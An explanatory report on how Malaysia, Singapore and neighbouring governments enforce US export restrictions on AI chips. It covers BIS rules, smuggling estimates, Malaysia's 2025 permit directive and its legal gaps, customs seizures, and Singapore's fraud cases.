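# How Southeast Asian governments enforce restrictions on AI chips and computing power

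## AI chips, US export controls and the role of the host country

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. Companies usually buy them inside complete servers, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may obtain these chips, chiefly to keep them from China. Many of the chips are in or pass through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where American officials cannot forcibly inspect shipments or arrest suspects. Only the host government, meaning the government of the country where the chips or the data center are located, can do so. From 2025 onward these governments had to decide what to do about chips that seemed to be moving on to China, and about foreign companies that rented computing power in local data centers. Their choices help show whether host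 governments can be relied on to police who trains AI models in their territory.

### Why chips are the point of control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, explained the American reasoning most fully in a 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A developer first designs a model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, then trains the model on large quantities of data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs become useful. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips. Over a decade, leading developers have raised the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude. BIS concluded that a government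 can limit who trains such models by limiting who can assemble these clusters. It said it was worried about military planning, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The quantity of smuggled chips matters because a few dozen may serve a university laboratory but will not train a leading model, while tens of thousands might. An enforcement agency therefore achieves little if it stops many small parcels but misses one large buyer.

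### How US law reaches a chip abroad

An export control is a law that requires a government license before certain goods or technology can go to certain places or users, or be put to certain uses. The American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations, covers all US-origin items "wherever located". According to the bureau's *Guidance on reexports*, an item stays under the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold".

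Most advanced Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so US export regulations would not cover them on the basis of American origin alone. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set percentage of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of that technology. For advanced chips, this rule applies to every destination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

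Whether a covered item needs a license depends on its technical classification, its final destination, who will use it and for what. In most cases, a seller needs a license to supply any covered item to a company on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties. BIS can punish violators abroad with civil penalties or by barring them from receiving American exports.

### One server, three countries

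To illustrate the terms, suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan assembles a server full of Nvidia chips. A trading company in Singapore pays for it, and a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, installs it.

Taiwan's customs officers treat the shipment as an export, while BIS treats it as a re-export because an item under US jurisdiction is moving from one foreign country to another. If the Johor data center later sells the server to another Malaysian company, BIS calls that an in-country transfer and may require a license for it as well.

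Many Nvidia customers use Singapore as a central billing location, but few of the chips physically arrive there, according to Singaporean and Nvidia officials cited by the Taipei Times (2025). American lawmakers have pointed to the gap between Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue and the small number of chips delivered there as a possible sign of illicit onward shipment. The revenue figure cannot show whether this is happening, because legitimate and illicit sales look the same in Nvidia's accounts.

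A server flown from Taiwan is in transit if the aircraft stops in Singapore with the server still on board. If handlers move it to another aircraft, this is usually called transshipment. Both are ordinary parts of trade, and ports such as Singapore depend on them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a shipment that passes through one country on its way to another counts as a re-export to the final destination, so a server that stops in Malaysia on its way to Shenzhen is treated as going to China for licensing purposes.

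The Bureau of Industry and Security also defines the role of each party to the transaction. The Singapore trading company is the purchaser. A freight agent that takes possession of the server in order to deliver it is an intermediate consignee, and the Johor data center that receives it is the ultimate consignee. The end user is whoever "receives and ultimately uses" the item. This definition suits a machine tool better than a server, because the data center may receive the server but rent it to a company in Beijing. In that case, neither the data center nor its customer clearly both receives and uses the server.

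The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on end-use checks to find out whether a server is at its declared location. Its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* posts American officers abroad to carry them out. A pre-license check examines whether the buyer is genuine before Washington decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, an officer confirms that the buyer lawfully received the goods and is using them as declared.

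### Diversion and remote access

Export controls on AI chips can fail in Johor in two ways. In diversion, a server goes to a place or user other than the one on the declaration or license, for example when someone repacks it and flies it to Shanghai. In remote access, the server stays in Johor while a customer in another country uses it over a network, so no chip crosses a border for customs officers to intercept.

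In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, was in a Shanghai data center. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte then matched the serial numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the server got to China. It requires buyers to promise in writing that they will not divert servers, and it tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. If Bloomberg's report is right, the written promise did not prevent the server from leaving Malaysia, and Gigabyte traced it only about a year after the sale.

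Remote access leaves different traces from physical shipment, such as rental contracts, payment records and network logs, and the law has treated it differently too. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that US controls in April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centers outside China, subject to limits on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this access by requiring a license for chips that serve large Chinese customers in foreign data centers. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as bringing remote use into line with the older controls on physical shipment.

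Local or remote use of chips and their diversion are separate problems, and a government could solve one completely and still have the other, but public discussion has often conflated them. Fortune (2025) covered both in one article. It reported that Malaysian officials were checking reports in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had used Nvidia chips inside Malaysia, a case of local or remote use. It also described Singapore's inquiry into possible diversion of servers that had gone from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia and whose final destination was unknown.

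### Why Washington needs the host government

US jurisdiction over the Johor server rests on American law, which American courts will enforce against people and assets within their reach. In the largest such case so far, the Justice Department indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro and had a company executive arrested. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. International law bars a state from using police powers on another state's territory without that state's consent, so BIS cannot search the Johor warehouse, seize the server or detain its manager. Extradition of a suspect goes through the local courts.

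Even an end-use check needs the host country's cooperation. Under rules from October 2022, the United States may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent such checks, the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told its clients. This gives Washington some leverage over a country that wants more chips, but it does not help recover chips that have already left.

When host governments act, they apply their own laws. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The sender had declared them as "computer components", and they were bound for another destination in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The legal basis was a Malaysian permit requirement that has covered such shipments since 2025. Singapore's prosecutors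 likewise used domestic law when they charged three men in early 2025 with fraud, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

An onward sale of AI chips may violate BIS regulations without breaking Malaysian or Singaporean law, in which case the local police have no offense to investigate. They can often act if the paperwork is false, because lying to customs or to a supplier is usually illegal under local law. A smuggler who declares the goods honestly is harder to charge unless the host country has its own controls on the chips.

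### US pressure on the region, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first chip controls, which restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment used to make the chips. A year later, it changed the technical thresholds and extended the license requirement to more countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). To stop Chinese companies from buying through offices elsewhere, the 2023 rules also required a license for sales to any buyer, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

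Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not on the longer list, so a Johor data center without a Chinese parent could keep buying advanced chips without a US license, as long as the seller did not know of a forbidden use or destination. BIS came to see this as a weakness. When it explained its next rule, it cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips.

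The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any end user in any country. Licensing officers had to consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures that the recipient accepted. The terms were easiest for close allies and hardest for embargoed countries. The four Southeast Asian countries fell in between, with limits on how much computing power they could import. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

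In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The replacement was slow to arrive. Most of the rule formally remained in force until BIS rescinded it in November 2026, and until then, as Morrison Foerster observed, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

With no general rule in force, Washington pressed individual governments. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, and American officials were looking into whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore. DeepSeek has said that it bought its chips before the controls took effect. By March, Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, as Fortune (2025) reported. In early July, Bloomberg described a draft Commerce Department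 rule that would have required licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, with some relief for American and allied companies already operating there. The department did not issue that draft in 2025, but both governments could see from it what might follow if they did nothing, and Malaysia announced its own permit requirement within two weeks of the report. BIS imposed a license requirement on both countries, and on Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, in the rule of November 2026.

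US policy toward China both tightened and loosened over these years. In April 2025 BIS began to require licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it lifted the restriction. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. The rule set a ceiling of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), the US measure that combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of each operation. Case-by-case review applies only to shipments from the United States. Re-exports of the same chips still face a presumption of denial, so a license to ship an H200 to Shanghai is harder to get if the chip is in Johor than if it is in California.

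### How many chips have leaked

Nobody has counted the chips that reached China in breach of US controls, so all published figures are inferred from partial evidence. The most detailed comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. This is a median estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figures measure computing power, so one newer chip may count as two or more H100s. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate covers every route into the country, not only Southeast Asia, and excludes remote access.

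Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first, based on diversion, started with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. Epoch AI reduced this total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more, because the known cases are multiplied by 1.25 if investigators detect 80% of all diversion, but by ten if they detect 10%. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

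On the resale side, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

The two results overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but the underlying evidence is thin. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the diversion database. One is the Supermicro indictment, which no court had decided when Epoch AI published its estimate. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia's inspectors cataloged at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of those 50,000 chips may have been diverted.

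Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 flow at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on the think tank's method.

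There is much less evidence for Southeast Asia alone. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap because the sender has to deceive Malaysian customs, while the importer has less to hide, since selling these chips is legal inside China. The gap could also have innocent explanations. Import records commonly name the country where goods were made, and export records the country to which they were sent, so a server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. At the server prices in Epoch AI's list of cases,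 $3 billion would buy very roughly 120,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole gap were smuggled chips, Malaysia would account for roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median worldwide estimate.

Individually documented cases add up to far less than the customs gap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers it almost certain that its findings understate the real volume. In October 2026, Malaysian authorities intercepted a single consignment worth nearly as much, $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The customs gap is more than 200 times the value of the shipments C4ADS documented,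 and the true figure for the region could lie almost anywhere between the two, or above both.

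## Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement for US AI chips

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that advanced AI chips could no longer leave or pass through the country without a permit. The US government had complained that chips were going to China through third countries (SpaceDaily, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025). MITI used an existing provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Parliament had passed to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. As a result, it is still unclear whether ordinary exporters of AI chips are legally required to apply for the permit.

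### The centrifuge factory behind the Strategic Trade Act

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port. Inspectors found thousands of parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in its containers. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made them at a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The order came from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The company said it had believed the parts were oil and gas equipment, and a Malaysian police inquiry found no evidence that it knew otherwise.

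Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time. The authorities held Khan's middleman, B.S.A. Tahir, under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. In April 2004, a few months after the network came to light, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control the export, transit and transshipment of goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction. MITI's *Malaysia's Strategic Trade Control* (2020) cites the resolution as the international basis of the Strategic Trade Act. The Act came into force on January 1, 2011, according to MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025).

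The Act has different rules for listed and unlisted goods. The minister can add an item to the Strategic Items List by an order in the government gazette. Under section 9, anyone who exports, transships or brings a listed item in transit then needs a permit, no matter who the buyer is or what the exporter believes. Section 12 is a catch-all control that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects they will be used for a "restricted activity". Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) defined this as any activity that supports the development, production, handling or use of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities.

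A catch-all suits a case like the Shah Alam factory because the duty is triggered by suspicion, so it burdens only exporters with a dubious customer. Machined metal parts have many innocent uses, and a list covering all such parts would burden much of Malaysian industry. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) record two section 12 directives that MITI issued, one in December 2024 on certain ball bearings and one in August 2025 on items usable in nuclear or missile programs. AI chips are different because they are easy to identify, and the buyers who worry Washington mostly want them for commercial AI models.

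The Act also gives Malaysian officers police powers that American officials lack in the country. Under the 2010 bill, customs officers, police and other authorized officers could enter and search premises, ships and aircraft, seize goods and records, and arrest suspects. They could also recall a ship that had already left port.

### What Directive No. 1/2025 requires

The rule is MITI's six-page *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The Controller is the MITI official who administers the Act, with a staff called the Strategic Trade Secretariat.

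An annex specifies which chips the directive covers, mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second, as usually given on a chip's datasheet, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The directive covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. Nvidia's H100, at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800.

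Less powerful chips may also be covered if they have a high performance density, defined in the annex as TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 is covered if its density is 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is covered if its density is 3.2 or more. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the main category mirrors the American one. Both narrowly exclude Nvidia's H20, because its TPP of about 2,370 is just under 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 is below 3.2.

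Another category covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain these chips. Without it, a trader could avoid the rule by shipping chips inside servers.

Paragraph 3 of the directive requires a person to notify the secretariat if they intend to export, transship or bring in transit a covered chip and know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use it in connection with a restricted activity. They must give at least 30 days' notice. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment may go ahead. If it may, the person must apply for a permit.

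MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* provides the form for this notice. The applicant gives the chip model, manufacturer, quantity and country of origin, along with the end user's name and address, and must state whether the end user is a military body or has been under sanctions. The applicant also gives the route, carrier, final destination and air waybill number. The applicant emails the form, and the secretariat replies by email to say whether a permit is necessary. A single-use permit covers one destination and is valid for six months. MITI also offers companies with an approved internal compliance program two-year permits for repeated shipments. The guideline allows these longer permits for AI chips case by case.

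The permit application must include the manufacturer's export classification of the product and a re-export license "from originating countries", which the guideline's checklist specifies as an American re-export license, where one applies. This may be the directive's most consequential requirement, because a company that needs a Malaysian permit for H100s bound for China cannot complete its application without a license from BIS, which presumes that it will refuse one. In such a case Malaysia applies the American decision through its own permit process, and shipping without the permit is a Malaysian offense. MITI nevertheless repeated in November 2026 that Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

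The penalties depend on intent. An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million), or both, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit. The maximums are half as high for someone who acts without intent or knowledge. Malaysia's 2010 bill described this person as one who did not know that shipping without a permit was unlawful. The bill proposed ten years and 10 million ringgit as minimum punishments for knowing breaches, but they are now the maximums. The largest fine for a company is less than half the value of the shipment that customs officers seized in October 2026, so a smuggler has more to fear from prison and losing the goods than from the fine.

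Freight forwarders also carry legal liability. MITI told them this when inviting them to an October 2025 workshop it ran with the US State Department's export control program. Forwarders often handle cargo without owning it and may be the only party with an office in Malaysia. The Straits Times reported that US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through shipping and forwarding companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

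### Whether an exporter without suspicion must notify

MITI published a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the same day it issued the directive. The statement, the directive and the guideline differ on basic points.

| | MITI's statement | MITI's directive | MITI's guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | High-performance AI chips of US origin | Chips and computers above the thresholds, from any country | Same as the directive |
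| Who must act | Anyone who exports, transships or brings them in transit | Anyone who also knows or suspects a link to a restricted activity | Anyone whose product meets the thresholds or might meet them |
| What they must do | Hold a permit | Give 30 days' notice, then apply for a permit if the secretariat allows the shipment | File the form 30 days ahead and wait to hear whether a permit is necessary |

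The directive is not limited to chips of US origin, so a smuggler could not avoid it by arguing that chips made in Taiwan fall outside that category. The disagreement over origin therefore matters less than it seems.

The disagreement over whether the rule requires suspicion is much more serious. Suppose a Malaysian company sells surplus H100 servers to a Chinese firm that makes shopping software, and has no reason to connect the buyer with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The company needs a permit according to MITI's press statement, but has nothing to notify under paragraph 3 of the directive. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim took the view that, on a plain reading, no notice is due without knowledge or suspicion of such a use, but added that MITI might still insist on notice in every case. Baker McKenzie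 was similarly unsure how MITI would treat sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications.

There are good grounds for the narrow reading. MITI described the duty in almost the same words when it announced the ball bearing directive, and nobody thinks every Malaysian exporter of ball bearings must notify the government. Even the press statement cites section 12 as its legal basis and describes the condition of knowledge or suspicion, although it loosely adds that the item might be "misused". American fears about AI chips, such as autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, do not easily fit the condition, because they fall outside the definition of a weapon of mass destruction in Malaysia's bill. Courts in common-law countries such as Malaysia also usually resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal provision in favor of the accused.

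MITI could reply with paragraph 5 of its directive, under which "any person" who intends to ship the chips must apply for a permit once the authority has decided to let the shipment proceed. Paragraph 5 does not repeat the condition of suspicion, but it describes what happens after a notice, so the more natural reading is that it applies only to people who had to give one. MITI might have a better argument based on the Controller's general powers, which the directive also cites. Under the 2010 bill, these included issuing directives on how exporters should screen their shipments, so MITI could plausibly require a form from every exporter. But the bill attached no penalty to ignoring such a screening directive, and the offense that the guideline describes is failing to comply with section 12(1), which again raises the question of suspicion.

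A prosecutor might also try to show that suspicion was reasonable in most of these cases. The definition of a restricted activity covers transactions with people engaged in weapons work, so a sale to a Chinese institute with a known nuclear or missile program would probably qualify, whatever the institute wanted the chips for. A hidden buyer would also help the prosecutor's case, since an exporter who does not know who will receive the servers cannot easily rule out a weapons program. A sale to the shopping-software company would be harder to fit within the definition.

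In practice, an exporter who has no suspicions should still file the form. Under the guideline, exporters are expected to file if their product meets the thresholds or if they cannot tell whether it does. Filing means a month's delay and some disclosure, but a company that relies on the narrow reading and does not file risks losing its goods for the length of an investigation. On the present wording, a court seems more likely to acquit than convict an honest exporter who did not file.

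MITI updated its copy of the directive in December 2025, four months after Rahmat Lim published its analysis, but did not clear this up. The update kept the condition of knowledge or suspicion in paragraph 3.

### Why the Strategic Items List matters

MITI could settle the question by adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, because section 9 requires a permit for listed goods even when no one suspects misuse. In July 2025, the ministry said the directive would close gaps while it reviewed whether to list them.

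A year later, AI chips were still not on the list. Malaysia notified its trade restrictions to the World Trade Organization on July 17, 2026, and the WTO's entry (2026) describes AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods". It classifies the measure as non-automatic licensing, meaning officials may refuse a license, and cites the security exception in world trade law and Resolution 1540. The notification shows that the permit requirement was in force in mid-2026 and that the government regarded it as a license for exports of AI chips generally. It cannot broaden section 12, because notifying trading partners does not amend a Malaysian statute. MITI's index of the legislation, *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, dated the list's latest amendment to June 2, 2025, six weeks before the directive. In November 2026, MITI was still describing the July 2025 requirement as the rule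 for outgoing chips.

Some AI servers may also need a permit under section 9, because the Strategic Items List already contains certain high-performance computers, integrated circuits and encryption equipment. Baker McKenzie warned its clients that a product meeting one of those older descriptions needs a permit whether or not it appears in the directive's annex. The directive refers to several of these entries and adds the AI thresholds to them, which is odd in a document about unlisted goods. A prosecutor with a weak case under section 12 could have an engineer test the server against the older entries instead. The prosecutor would then not need to prove what the exporter suspected, but the result would depend on the technical details of each machine.

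MITI has not explained the delay. It may be partly procedural, because changing the list requires an order in the gazette. MITI has proposed replacing this with a simple notification, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a note on planned changes to the Act. In November 2025 MITI expected the amendments in 2026 but had not fixed a date. But the gazette requirement did not prevent MITI from revising the list in June 2025, so politics may explain more of the delay. In its July 2025 statement MITI endorsed trade in line with "multilaterally agreed commitments", and the AI chip thresholds were created by the US and have not been adopted by any multilateral body. With a catch-all directive, Malaysia could respond to the US within days without permanently adding the US thresholds to its own list.

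### What the permit leaves out

The directive applies to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. Importing AI chips requires no permit or license, as MITI confirmed in November 2026. The directive also does not cover sales between Malaysian companies, so a server can change hands several times between the port and the smuggler without any buyer or seller having to notify the secretariat. By then the original importer may know nothing useful or may no longer exist. Customs officers receive an import declaration, but it records goods for duty and statistics and does not identify who will use the chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the trade minister said on December 1, 2026, that Malaysia had asked the United States which companies were importing the chips.

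Using the chips inside Malaysia also requires no permit. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew there with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers and take the models home. The directive would not have applied to them even if they had come after July, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

The permit requirement does not apply to remote access either. The 2010 bill defined exports to include sending certain technology abroad electronically, but the annex lists only hardware, which stays in Malaysia when a foreign customer rents it. Teoh (2026) noted in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian rules do not require data centers to disclose their end users. MITI would therefore often not know about such rentals.

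These omissions hinder efforts to stop smuggling mainly by limiting the evidence available, because the government starts to look at a chip only when it is about to leave the country. They are a more serious problem for controlling who trains AI models, because a foreign developer can do all of its training in Malaysia without needing the permit.

### A server on its way to Hong Kong

Suppose a trader in Kuala Lumpur arranges to ship a server with eight H100s from Taiwan through Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, to a buyer in Hong Kong. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the shipment needs an American license that the trader almost certainly cannot get.

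The directive covers the server at Port Klang whether it stays on the same ship or dockworkers move it to another, including in the free trade zones, where customs rules are otherwise lighter. The only ships it doesn't cover are those that pass through Malaysian waters, for example in the Strait of Malacca, without calling at a port. The trader has to give notice 30 days before the server arrives. The voyage from Taiwan takes about a week, so the notice is due about three weeks before the ship sails.

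A smuggler will not send the form, because an official at the secretariat who received an accurate one could stop the shipment without inspecting it. The form would show eight H100s, a buyer in Hong Kong and no American authorization. The route would also be suspicious, because Hong Kong is close to Taiwan and Port Klang is thousands of kilometers out of the way.

If the trader files no form, the next chance to catch the shipment is when the ship arrives, and the customs officer then has much less information. The cargo manifest lists a sender, a recipient, a weight and a short description such as "computer parts". Port Klang handles more than 14 million standard containers a year, and officers can open very few of them. If they do open this one, the case becomes easy again, because the model number shows that the server contains H100s, which are far above the threshold, and the manufacturer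 can use the serial number to find the first customer. The officers can then seize the server for the false description alone, which is an offense under the Customs Act 1967 regardless of what the trader suspected about weapons.

Enforcement is difficult when a trader describes the server truthfully but never notifies the secretariat. An officer who sees an H100 server bound for Hong Kong without a permit will probably detain it. The trader can answer that the buyer is a video-game company and that nobody had reason to suspect a weapons program. The officer cannot tell what the trader knew or who is behind the company in Hong Kong. On the narrow reading of section 12, the officer should release the server unless it meets one of the older entries on the Strategic Items List.

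A smuggler can also import a server openly and install it in a Malaysian data center, with no duty to notify the authorities, then ship it to Hong Kong months later. That shipment counts as an ordinary export, and notice is due 30 days before departure, but the customs officer at the port has no permit record linking the outgoing box to the server that came in. Once the server has been unloaded in Hong Kong, Malaysian officers can only investigate the people still in Malaysia.

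### Enforcement since April 2025

Malaysian police began investigating alleged AI chip diversion three months before the directive. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail said police opened the case after American allegations that buyers were illicitly obtaining AI chips and diverting them through Malaysia. Investigators want to know whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as fronts. MITI is leading the investigation under the Strategic Trade Act, with help from customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. Involving the central bank and the tax authority makes sense because payment records may help identify buyers who don't appear in shipping papers.

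More than a year and a half into the investigation, Saifuddin called it very complex and said only that the police had kept MITI informed. He did not say whether the evidence supported the allegations. Prosecution may also be difficult because the directive did not exist when the investigation began. For shipments made before the directive, a prosecutor would have to prove a false declaration, a connection with weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the older list.

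A separate inquiry in 2025 examined reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia for AI development. It found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors, but that finding is limited because a company that uses chips inside Malaysia is not trading in them.

On October 15, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 30 servers, worth about 49.5 million ringgit ($12.2 million), in the free trade zone where they had seized the 72 servers in June. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reported that the sender had again used a false label, this time "electronic components". The servers had come from one Asian country and were going to another. The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said that the sender had routed them through Malaysia to avoid restrictions at the next destination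 and had no permit to re-export them. The authorities called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation. Fortune reported that Aspalila would not name the countries, so it is not publicly known whether the servers were bound for China.

Customs officials believe that a single syndicate was behind both shipments and at least three other attempts, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October cases alone total 102.4 million, so the others were probably small. Officials did not say how many chips the servers held. If each had eight, a common configuration, the two seizures would amount to about 800 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling into China.

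Still, the seizures show that Malaysian officers will inspect and confiscate this cargo and can link one shipment to another. They also suggest how officials read the law, since customs said in both cases that re-export required a permit, and press accounts mention no suspicion of a weapons program. But the false labels gave customs a separate reason to act, so neither seizure shows whether an exporter who labels the cargo truthfully and has no suspicion about its use needs a permit.

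In November 2026, deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told Parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review, under domestic law, of chips that may already have left the country, as Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. MITI and customs are to determine whether companies that brought chips into Malaysia, or routed them through it, re-exported them legally, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026). They are examining imports by Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, among others. The reviewers have customs declarations but no import permits, and the declarations are least reliable for the shipments that matter most. Visiting the data centers might tell them more, because a company that imported a thousand servers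 but can show only six hundred has to account for the rest.

MITI's public statements on the chips give no figures for notices received or for permits granted and refused, so an outsider cannot tell whether legitimate exporters use the permit system at all. If the secretariat has handled hundreds of forms, most of the trade passes through official channels and smugglers are easier to spot, but if it has handled only a few, the directive mainly gives customs officers a legal reason to hold a suspicious crate once they have found it. The press accounts of the seizures and the police investigation report no charges or convictions. Some breaches may never come to court, because a 2017 amendment lets the minister, with the public prosecutor's approval, make offenses under the Act compoundable, meaning that an offender can pay a sum to avoid prosecution. Regulations for this followed in 2022, according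 to MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022).

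## Singapore's fraud prosecutions over AI servers

Singapore's main criminal case over AI chips relies on an ordinary fraud offense rather than an export permit requirement like Malaysia's. Prosecutors accuse executives of Aperia, a local technology group, of lying to the server makers Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers they were buying. By mid-November 2026, the case had grown to include five people and six companies. None of the charges police have described is for breaking an export control, and police and press accounts report no verdict.

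### Singapore's policy on foreign export controls

On February 18, 2025, eight days before the first arrests, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. He gave the American chip rules as an example (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). Singapore does enforce controls that groups of countries have agreed on. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits to export, transship or move in transit the goods on a national list. The list follows four international regimes covering conventional arms, missiles, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, none of which is the source of the American thresholds for AI chips.

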